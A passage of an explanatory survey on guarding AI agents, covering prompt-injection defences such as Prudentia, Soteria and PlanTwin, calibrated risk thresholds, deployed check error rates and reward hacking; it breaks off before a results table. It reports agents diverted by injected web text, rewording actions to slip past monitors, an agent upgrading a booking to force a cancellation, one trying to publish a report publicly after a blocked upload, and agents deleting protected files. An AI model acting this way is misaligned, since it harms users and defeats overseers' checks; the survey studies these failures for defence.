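The *dual LLM pattern* lessens this drawback. The software stores the page's text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A second, isolated model extracts the delivery date into another variable. The planner puts that variable in the email without reading its contents, so the planner's context stays trusted.

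How an operator combines the two rules decides what they protect. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that passes *either* rule. The table compares this with a stricter policy that requires both:

| Email | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Either rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details to the supplier | Pass | Pass | Sent | Sent |
| Customer summary to the supplier | Pass | Fail | Sent | Blocked |
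| Order details to the address on the web page | Fail | Fail | Blocked | Blocked |
| Order details to the supplier, after the planner has read the web page | Fail | Pass | Sent | Blocked |

Allowing emails that satisfy either rule lets a user share confidential data on purpose while preventing an injected instruction from leaking it. But it also lets the customer summary through if the assistant included it by mistake, because no untrusted data was involved. To prevent this, a company has to apply the permitted-flow rule to every email. Requiring both rules also blocks the harmless email in the last row, which someone would then have to approve.

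### Prudentia

Enforcement of this kind can make a planner fail tasks it could otherwise complete. A planner that hasn't been given the rules may read an untrusted page it doesn't need and then be blocked from acting. In previous work, such defences reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which emails, files and web pages may contain injected instructions.

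Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, presented an alternative called Prudentia at the ICLR 2026 conference. It runs on top of FIDES, an earlier agent that enforces labels with the dual LLM pattern. Prudentia leaves the enforcement alone and changes what the planner is able to take into account:

- The description of each tool now includes its rule, and the planner keeps track of the label on its own context. It can therefore predict which calls the software will block.
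- Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
- The planner can ask the user to *endorse* the untrusted text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

The language model can still make a bad plan, but the software decides whether each call complies. If the planner ignores a rule, the worst result is a blocked call or a question to the user. If the same rule were written in a value function's prompt instead, a model's mistake could allow the email to be sent.

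Prudentia deliberately offers no matching way to relabel secret data as public. Kolluri and colleagues explain that whether such relabeling is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user has to approve each disclosure separately. This dependence on the situation is the difficulty that contextual integrity describes.

They measure autonomy by counting how often the agent would need a person. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of calls that don't comply with the rules. Then

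human-in-the-loop load = Σ v(τ_i), over the successfully completed tasks

TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v(τ_i) ≤ k

TCR stands for task completion rate. For example, if an agent completes two of four tasks without approvals, completes a third with three approvals, and fails the fourth, its load is 3. Its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%.

On AgentDojo, the results with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

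| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (TCR@0) | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels alone removed about a third of the approvals. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The approval load excludes failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often, but the 2.5-percentage-point difference in completion is too small to explain a drop of almost half.

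These figures measure convenience more than security. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed the user would grant them. They also assumed users would notice and stop any action caused by an injection, which ruled out any successful attack on AgentDojo. They acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start approving them without thinking.

WASP tests security more directly. It places prompt injections in simulated GitLab and Reddit sites from VisualWebArena, the benchmark family that Koh and colleagues used. In each of its 84 test cases, the user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the site contains injected text meant to divert it. Depending on the model, the injections diverted an agent without labels in 15–29% of the GitLab cases and 36–61% of the Reddit cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. With every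 model, Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the agent without labels, probably because the injected text didn't distract it. With o3-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3%.

WASP's tasks suit this defence unusually well, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. An office assistant answering a supplier's question has to use the supplier's message to decide what to do, so it would need an endorsement or approvals. The labels were also easy to assign. The researchers marked everything users wrote as untrusted and the site's own buttons and fields as trusted. Labelling a company's files is harder, because someone has to decide who may read each record.

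Kolluri and colleagues' guarantee covers prompt injection only if the labels and rules are correct and the user, planner and tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover errors the planner makes by misinterpreting the task or generating a false fact.

### Soteria

Many company policies concern procedures, such as checking a booking before cancelling it. Written rules can capture these procedures better than labels can. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that verifies its plan against such rules, then consults the plan if it runs into trouble.

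1. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policies and tool descriptions into logical formulas. People check these and add any that are missing, which took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks.
2. For each request, the planner writes a flowchart of tool calls and the conditions for each branch.
3. A program verifier checks every path through the flowchart. Each call must have valid inputs, the plan must not get stuck, and no path may break a rule. If the plan fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes, the agent continues with the best partly verified plan.
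4. The agent carries out the task with the remaining steps of the plan in view. Before each call, a monitor checks the rules again and blocks the call if it would break one.
5. After a block, the agent looks for another route in the plan.

An airline's rule that nobody may cancel a booking after flying part of it becomes

∀ c: Cancel. ∃ c′: CheckNotFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ same booking ∧ result(c′) = true

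In words, every cancellation c must come after a check c′ on the same booking, and that check must have found that no flight has been flown. Before the agent calls any tool, the verifier would reject a plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it, because no path includes the required check.

The formulas can also refer to where a value came from. The notation c′.r ⇝ c.x means that input x of call c depends on the result of an earlier call c′. An office could therefore write

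∀ c: SendToOutsider. ¬∃ c′: ReadCustomerFile. c′.r ⇝ c.body

which forbids any email to an outsider whose text depends on the customer file. This does much the same job as a confidentiality label, as long as the software records the dependence correctly when a language model writes the summary.

None of the 98 rules in the experiments does this. The four email rules require a message to have a subject, a body and an @ sign in the recipient's address, and require the agent to read a message before deleting it. The email with the customer file attached would satisfy all four.

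He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, and longer jobs with files and other tools. They report no violations and 1.7 times the task success of the best baselines.

The researchers counted violations against the same 98 rules that the monitor enforces. A monitor that blocks every rule-breaking call will score zero violations, so the result shows that the monitor works as intended but not that the agent followed the airline's policy. For example, one rule in plain language sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but its formula accepts either amount in either case. Paying $100 for a delay would therefore not be recorded as a violation. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, which makes the rules more accurate but less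 independent of the test.

The 1.7 refers to tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with the best baseline chosen separately for each measure, the results are:

| Share of tasks | Best baseline | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no rule broken | 27.5% | 46.9% |
| Completed, with or without violations | 40.4% | 46.9% |

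Soteria's lead in task completion, regardless of violations, is therefore about 1.2 times, and it isn't consistent. On the file-and-tool jobs with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 18.6% of the tasks, while the same model without guardrails completed 30.2%. However, the unguarded model completed only 11.6% without a violation.

The stricter measure still makes sense, because a task score can count a breach as a success. In one unguarded run, an agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. It then cancelled that booking and another without checking whether either had been partly flown. The run received full credit on the benchmark because the user had asked for the cancellations.

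Adding the components one at a time shows which of them matter. On the airline tasks, success without violations rose as follows:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| + verification | 46% | 32% |
| + reusable sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| + monitor | 60% | 62% |

Verifying the plan had little effect by itself. The largest improvement came from the monitor, which can block any call. But a monitor without a verified plan did less well: AgentSpec, which enforces written rules at runtime, reached 50% and 36% with the same two models. This supports He and colleagues' view that an agent needs an alternative course of action when a call is blocked.

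Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is uncertain in at least one setting. With GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% over five runs and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. With that model, Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as the unguarded agent, because it writes a new plan after each user message.

The same experiments compare written rules with a language model as judge. Across the four models' airline runs, there were 93 violations without a guardrail, 82 with NeMo Guardrails, which asks a language model about each call, and 50 with one monitor that uses written rules and 60 with another. The monitors with written rules had fewer violations overall, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the differences were small, and one of these monitors had slightly more violations than NeMo Guardrails. A written rule helps only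 if the monitor can express it fully and apply it at the right moment.

### Limiting what the planner sees

All these checks work only if the planner itself is allowed to see the data. But Koh and colleagues' value function sends its screenshots to GPT-4o, which runs on another company's servers. If the rule is that customer data must not leave the company, the planner could break it just by opening a customer file and scoring the page.

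*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data away from a cloud planner. Software on the user's side converts each file into a short record. It identifies the file's type and role, removes names and secrets, replaces exact values with broad categories, and writes the result in a fixed format with no free text. The customer file might become "artifact 17: structured record, restricted, recent, medium-sized, can be compared". The planner requests operations on artifact 17, and a local program called the gatekeeper checks each request, runs it on the real file and returns only a sanitised result.

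Details that are harmless on their own can identify a file when combined, so the gatekeeper also keeps a disclosure budget for each file. Each field it reveals uses up part of that budget, for example 0.5 points for the file's type, 2 for its role, 1 for its sensitivity, 1 for each tag describing its contents and 3 for each link to another file. If the limit were 5 points, the gatekeeper could reveal the type, role, sensitivity and one tag, which total 4.5, but would then refuse to reveal a link.

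Yu and colleagues tested this on 60 synthetic tasks that contained passwords, keys and personal details. They scored plans from 0 to 1 by how well the operations that the gatekeeper approved matched a list of expected ones. This doesn't measure whether the finished task succeeded. With the planner Kimi K2.5, the results were:

| What the planner receives | Plan quality | Sensitive items exposed |
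|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.843 | 100% |
| Text after pattern-based redaction | 0.887 | 16.5% |
| PlanTwin's records | 0.808 | 0% |

Plan quality fell by only 0.01 for MiniMax M2.5 but by 0.14 for Gemini 3 Flash. The best small model running entirely on the user's machine scored 0.567, so keeping the cloud planner had some benefit.

Redaction relies on written patterns, and on coding tasks it missed 88% of the sensitive items, such as passwords inside connection strings. PlanTwin let none through because its fixed format has no field for a password. When the researchers switched off its redaction stage, the listed secrets still didn't reach the planner.

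A record without secrets can still reveal which file it describes. A simulated attacker with background knowledge tried to pick the right file out of 15, and succeeded 33.5% of the time from the type alone, 78.6% with the role added and 94.1% from all the disclosed fields. This experiment applied no budget. Yu and colleagues use the result to justify having one, but they don't measure how much the budget lowers the attacker's success. Cutting the budget to a quarter of its normal size reduced plan quality from 0.801 to 0.513.

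For a planner that scores its options, these records would add protection that the score can't provide, because they limit what leaves the company during planning. They could also improve the scoring. The conversion keeps the word "restricted", so a value function could mark down any plan that sends a restricted item to an outsider. But it would have less information in close cases, since a file with one address and a file with 500 might differ only in their size category. The planner could also still propose emailing artifact 17 to the supplier, so the gatekeeper would need its own rule about recipients, such as permitted flow.

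### Tests of the 2024 proposal on privacy and security

A search of research preprints found no experiment that puts a privacy or security classifier inside a tree search's value function and measures both violations and completed tasks, though several studies did something similar.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) reports attacks on Koh and colleagues' planner. The attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the proposer alone and 26% when the value function chose among its suggestions. The value function was the ordinary task score with no safety rule, and these figures apply only when the attacker does not target it. Some attacks probably failed because a diverted agent makes less progress on the user's task. That effect would not help against a leak that also completes the task.

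*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) tests the classifier without the search. Its benchmark, SafeWebWorld, gives a model the user's goal, a security policy, a web page and one proposed action. The model predicts what will happen, cites the decisive evidence and chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or block it. This is close to the verdict a safety value needs, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can rank alternative actions or whether an agent finishes its task. The decisive evidence also comes from the page, so the benchmark doesn't cover breaches that depend on a copied value's hidden origin.

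Dihan and colleagues' tree search has no privacy rule. Prudentia and Soteria take the rules into account when planning, but they don't score the branches of a search tree.

Adding labels to a tree search would also require more than a new term in the score, because each saved state would need its own labels, which the planner would have to restore when it backtracked. A harder problem is that the value function reads every page the search visits, including untrusted ones, and its scores determine which branch the agent follows. Under a strict reading of the trusted-action rule, the choice of branch would then be untrusted even if the proposer had never seen the untrusted page. The dual LLM pattern suggests a partial solution, isolating the value function's model and letting it return only a number. This would prevent an injected instruction from reaching the proposer through the value function,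 but the instruction could still raise or lower a score.

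## Setting the threshold, and what the agent does when no plan passes

A classifier or a safety value estimates risk, and the operator has to decide how much risk is enough to reject a plan. A stricter threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless actions. Because most actions are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more flags than there are violations.

Suppose the office assistant takes 10,000 actions, ten of which would break a rule, and a check catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The check would flag nine of the ten violations and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Catching every violation would add only one correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

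Whether 8% is good enough depends on the costs. For its automated code reviewer, OpenAI weighs the benefit of reporting a possible bug against the cost of checking the report and the damage from a false alarm:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

A flag is worth raising if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose a leak would cause 1,000 minutes of work for the company, a person needs two minutes to check a flag, and a false alarm wastes another five. A flag is then worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above about 0.7%. Flags that are right 8% of the time are well above this threshold, as long as the person checking them notices the real violations.

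### Errors over a long task

A small error rate per step can become a large one over a whole task. If each step carries a 1% chance of an unflagged violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 30 steps is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator would need to cut the risk per step to about 0.17%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. A check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would interrupt about 26% of harmless 30-step tasks at least once.

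The steps may not be independent. If one blind spot causes all the misses, they may cluster in the same few tasks, and the chance per task could be as low as 1%. If two misses never occur in the same task, the chance is 30%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't require independence because, like Wang's shared risk budget, it adds up the separate chances of failure. The paper proposes three checks, covering the user's intent and policies, the current surroundings, and the action as it happens. If the requirements they check hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, or at least 97% when each probability is 99%.

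Measuring those probabilities is harder. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so methods that assume independent samples don't apply directly. Checks that use the same language model can also fail together. Replacing the model means measuring everything again.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

A risk estimate is calibrated if, among plans rated at 10% risk, about 10% break the rule. Learned estimates often aren't, but an operator can still choose a threshold with a known miss rate through *conformal calibration*, which uses only the order of the scores. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to robots as follows:

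1. Collect n violations that played no part in training the check, and score each one for risk.
2. Choose δ, the share of violations that the check may miss.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Reject any new action that scores at or above the threshold.

A new violation then gets past the check with probability at most δ. This bound holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor classifier typically raises more false alarms. The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means the new violation comes from the same mix of cases as those in the calibration set.

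For δ = 2%, the operator needs at least 49 examples of violations. If the office assistant leaks data in one task out of 1,000, collecting them would take about 49,000 tasks. The guarantee is also an average over all violations, so the check can meet it and still miss most violations of a rare kind.

### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

Mootz and colleagues wanted to know how many of a filter's false alarms come from the information it receives. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball to a goal through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The filter checks each proposed action, which consists of five pushes, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses the action. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while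 the ball brakes to a stop afterward.

The planner works with a *latent*, a world model's numerical summary of the image and readings. If two situations have nearly the same latent but only one is dangerous, a filter that uses the latent may have to refuse the same action in both.

The researchers measure this problem by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. They then calculate the *overlap*, which is the share of safe actions that fall in cells that also contain a hazard. If 60 out of 100 harmless emails are in cells that include at least one leak, the overlap is 60%.

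They prove that the overlap is the lowest possible share of false alarms for a filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard in the data. Let cell j contain a_j safe actions and b_j hazards. To miss nothing, the filter must refuse every cell where b_j is at least 1, which also refuses all the safe actions there. Their share of all safe actions is

overlap = (Σ a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (Σ a_j over all cells)

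A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The researchers then compared filters built on three latents, each set to a 2% miss rate. These filters used a trained classifier instead of one decision per cell, so the share of safe actions they refused could be lower than the overlap.

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Runs stopped short | Goals reached |
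|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 61% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 31.8% | 68% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 22% | 72% |

The last two columns cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal. "Stopped short" means the ball had neither reached the goal nor touched anything after 60 actions.

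Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of these goals, but 48% of all 150 runs ended in a collision. The filter with the separate safety latent reduced collisions to 7% without lowering the share of goals reached. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to 4% and 1%, but they stopped most runs before the planner reached the goal.

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the filter that used the planner's own latent missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The researchers also tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, where the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter that used the separate safety latent classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

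A stricter threshold misses fewer hazards but refuses more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter with the planner's latent missed only 0.2% of hazards, it refused 67% of safe actions. At a 20% miss rate, it refused 4%. With the separate safety latent, the filter refused 28% and 4% at the same miss rates, so better information helped most when the threshold was strict.

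These results come from one simulated maze, and the overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, the overlap for the separate latent fell to 37%. The calibration also used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't strictly cover actions a planner chooses.

The office assistant faces the same limit when a screenshot doesn't show where an address came from, because no threshold can separate two drafts that look identical.

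### Keeping good plans in the search

A planner can also lose good plans before the safety check runs, because many searches discard low-scoring candidates to save computation. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for when to discard a candidate.

They first show that averaging more scores isn't enough. A language model rated possible next stops in 24 route-planning puzzles with 50 cities each. At points where the best next city wasn't the nearest, the model's scores ranked the best city about fifth on average, whether it scored each option once or 16 times. With 16 scores per option, a search that kept only the top four options would have discarded the best city at 64.4% of these points. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias, so averaging the 20 verdicts in Koh and colleagues' value function could also leave a bias in place.

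PAC-CF therefore calibrates how far behind the leader a candidate may fall:

1. The original search runs on a set of calibration tasks and records the candidates' scores at each decision point.
2. A verifier then identifies which candidates led to a correct solution.
3. At each decision point with a correct option, the researchers measure how far the best one scored behind the leader. They keep the largest gap for each task.
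4. They set a threshold τ that covers the gaps in about 95% of tasks.
5. In use, the planner discards a candidate only if it is more than τ behind the leader.

In one example, the task is to combine four numbers to make 24. Three possible steps score 82, 80 and 76, but only the one scoring 76 can lead to 24. A search that keeps the top two would discard it, while PAC-CF keeps it if τ is at least 6.

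PAC-CF guarantees that in at least 95% of new tasks, a correct option survives at every decision point that had one. This assumes that the new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks and that the original search would have found at least one correct option. The guarantee covers only the path the original search would have taken, and the search may leave that path once PAC-CF discards candidates. A new scoring model, search method or type of task requires a new calibration.

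Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF on arithmetic puzzles, block stacking and tool use with five search methods. On average, it reduced requests to the model by 6–9% and tokens by 7–10%. Task performance rose by 1.1 percentage points with a budget of 100 requests per task, but by only 0.2 points with 500, which could be chance. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came with the search method ToolTree.

PAC-CF reduces the risk of discarding good plans, but it doesn't screen out unsafe ones. The draft with the customer file always survives if it has the highest score, and a larger τ lets more low-scoring drafts survive. An operator could count a plan as correct only if it also breaks no rules. The guarantee would then make it more likely that a compliant plan reaches the safety check, but the researchers didn't test this.

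### Error rates of deployed checks

The most detailed figures for checks in everyday use come from coding agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether a risky action may run without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and can overrule the first.

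*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox.

| Check | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 8.5% |
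| Claude Code, both stages | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The rates in the last column aren't directly comparable. Claude Code's are shares of all tool calls in a sample of 10,000, while Codex's 0.9% is a share of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. Across all its actions, Codex's rate was 0.07%.

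Claude Code's two stages show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If its rates applied to the example of ten violations in 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would raise about 860 flags, nine of them real. Both stages together would raise about 48, eight of them real. Adding the second stage would remove about 800 false alarms but miss one more violation.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

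*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an external test of auto mode that produced a very different result, with a miss rate as high as 81%. In that test, 36.8% of the actions fell outside the classifier's scope. For instance, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without review, so the classifier never receives those edits and can't block them. This may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different cases.

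Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety testing company, fell from 12% to 7% after improvements to the classifier. These attacks were synthetic, so the figure doesn't show how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary use.

### Choosing a fallback

When every candidate fails the check, the agent needs a fallback. There are five main options:

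| Fallback | In the office example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Leave the email unsent and explain why | The task remains unfinished |
| Resample | Ask the proposer for more drafts | It may keep attaching the customer file |
| Replan with the reason | Tell the proposer which rule the drafts broke | The reason may be wrong or incomplete |
| Switch to a safe routine | Save the draft and close the customer file | The routine may not be safe from every state |
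| Ask a person | Show Maya the draft and the rule | She may approve it without reading |

Value-filtered decoding and Soteria instead lower their standard when nothing passes, though Soteria's monitor still checks each call.

Resampling works best when the proposer's suggestions vary. If they all share the same fault, telling the proposer why they were rejected should help. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for tabletop robots that uses this kind of feedback. An inspector model examines each plan before the robot acts. If the plan is unsafe, the inspector works out all the rules that apply and returns them to the planner. After three failed inspections, the robot asks a person for help.

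Three versions of the inspector correctly classified plans as safe or unsafe in 90.0–97.7% of 390 test cases. But when they correctly rejected a plan, their suggested corrections exactly matched the expected ones in only 35.3–67.1% of cases. An inexact correction can still be useful, but the planner may need several attempts.

Coding agents also replan after a block. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues use as an illustration, 720 required review and the reviewer rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Claude Code also tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try again. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, it asks the user, or ends the process if nobody is there to answer.

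A new plan can be worse than the original. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Every new plan has to go through the same check as the first.

How safe it is to ask a person depends on how carefully they check each request. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. The figures also come from the company that makes auto mode.

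People may pay more attention to one question about a whole plan than to 30 questions about single steps. In ordinary use, they reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. Prudentia reduces the number of requests by letting one approval cover several actions.

The agent also needs a rule for actions it can't assess. OpenHands, a toolkit for building software agents, can combine several risk analysers and asks the user by default if none of them can rate an action. When their ratings differ, it uses the most severe one instead of averaging them, because the analysers all examine the same input and their errors may be related.

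### When doing nothing causes harm

Refusing is safe only if the agent can stop where it is. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, braking works from *recoverable* states, where the ball can still stop without touching anything. They prove that braking from one recoverable state always leads to another. But if the filter misses a hazard and the ball leaves these states, the proof no longer applies and braking may come too late. A learned recovery policy such as ReGuard's has the same problem once no safe action is left.

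Office tasks also have states in which stopping does harm. Suppose the assistant cancels a courier booking to make a new one, and the check then blocks the new booking. If the assistant stops there, the customer gets no delivery, so the planner should have checked both steps before cancelling anything. Similarly, if the assistant has made a private folder public by mistake, outsiders can open the files until it acts, so the safe routine has to include making the folder private again.

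The planner should treat "do nothing" as another candidate plan, with its own task score and risk, because always permitting inaction amounts to assuming that its risk is zero.

A narrower refusal can avoid some of the harm. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check whether the residents have had enough to drink and bring water if needed. One room is closed for a medical procedure. The robot's second check blocks only that visit, so the residents in the other two rooms still get theirs. If the robot is outside the conditions it is certified for, it restricts the plan further or hands control to a person. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a system could meet their safety guarantee by blocking every action, and their framework sets no limit on how much a system may refuse.

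## How search and manipulated input weaken the check

A calibrated threshold limits how many violations a check misses in the mix of plans used for calibration, but search changes that mix. A planner generates many candidates and keeps the ones that score best. A plan can score well because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so search tends to pick out the evaluator's mistakes. This tendency is called *selection on error*.

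### More candidates, more chances for a mistake

Suppose each draft the office assistant considers has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the check wrongly passes 5% of unsafe drafts. The chance that a draft is unsafe and passes is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. For n independent drafts, the chance that at least one unsafe draft passes is 1 − 0.995^n, which is 9.5% for 20 drafts and 39% for 100.

An unsafe draft that passes does harm only if the planner chooses it. That depends on the task scores (the table assumes the check passes every safe draft):

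| Drafts compared | Risk if unsafe drafts score no better than safe ones | Risk if unsafe drafts always score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 39% |

In the middle column, the planner in effect picks at random from the approved drafts, and about 0.6% of those are unsafe however many there are. In the last column, the planner picks an unsafe draft if the check wrongly approves even one. The office assistant may be closer to the last column, because attaching the customer file saves the supplier from asking for the address. Even if only half of the unsafe drafts outscored every safe one, the chance of picking an unsafe draft would be about 5% with 20 drafts and 22% with 100.

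More candidates can also help. If the proposer attaches the customer file to nine drafts out of ten, a single draft is clean only 10% of the time, but a set of 20 includes at least one clean draft 88% of the time. The same set has a 60% chance of including a draft that contains the file but passes the check. A planner that prefers the approved draft with the lowest estimated risk can pick a clean one, while a planner that looks only at task scores may pick one with the file.

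Each retry is also another candidate that the check might miss. If an agent keeps rewording an unsafe email and the check evaluates each version independently with a 5% miss rate, the agent has a 14% chance of getting one through within three attempts and a 64% chance within 20. Claude Code limits such retries by asking the user after three blocks in a row.

These figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent. If the check has a blind spot, such as customer data inside an image, rewording the text doesn't change whether it catches a draft, but a proposer that starts putting the data in images will get past it every time. A second check on the chosen plan helps only if it has different blind spots. If it independently caught 90% of the unsafe drafts that reached it, it would cut the 39% risk to 3.9%.

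### Scores that rise while plans get worse

The same problem affects a value function that gives each plan a numerical score. Suppose the true quality of the plans averages 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the evaluator's errors have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, half of the top-scoring plan's lead over the average comes from error (second and third columns). For the last column, suppose also that one plan in 200 is worthless but has a feature that makes the evaluator rank it above everything else.

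| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | True quality if 1 in 200 plans fools the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

If the evaluator makes only ordinary random errors, a larger search still finds better plans, although the evaluator overrates them more and more. If the evaluator gives very high scores to a few bad plans, plan quality rises at first as the search grows and then falls, because a large search will probably find one of those plans.

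Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a rise and fall of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one reward model stand in for human judgement, trained other models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers for the imitations' scores. For picking the best of n answers, they fitted the stand-in's score with the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

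Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the imitation. The stand-in's score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls with further optimisation. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises d only from 1.43 to 1.90, so picking from a list is a fairly gentle form of optimisation. The experiments used written answers, so α and β would have to be measured separately for a planner's value function.

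### Violations that grow through feedback

An agent can also over-optimise gradually, without comparing many plans at once. Suppose the office assistant emails suppliers every week and tries to get faster replies. More detailed emails get faster replies, so each week it includes a little more about the customers. No email looks much worse than the last, but after two months the assistant is sending whole customer records.

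*In-context reward hacking* occurs when an agent's results improve over repeated rounds of feedback while its safety declines. It requires no attacker and no change to the model's weights. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from a 2024 study. A GPT-4 agent that tried to increase engagement with its tweets made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

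LCO, short for LLM-based Constraint Optimization, is a defence that leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Before the task starts, the model acts as a safety expert and writes three to five specific constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". LCO adds them to the user's instruction.
2. The model generates several candidate outputs or actions.
3. An evaluator rates each one for safety. For tweets, this is a tool that measures toxicity. For tasks that use software tools, it is GPT-4o.
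4. The model combines pairs of highly rated candidates into new ones and rewrites the poorly rated ones, in imitation of a genetic algorithm.
5. GPT-4o ranks all the candidates, old and new, by safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops.

Wan and colleagues tested LCO on tweets and on tool tasks in a simulated environment, where the risks included privacy leaks and financial loss. The results with and without LCO were:

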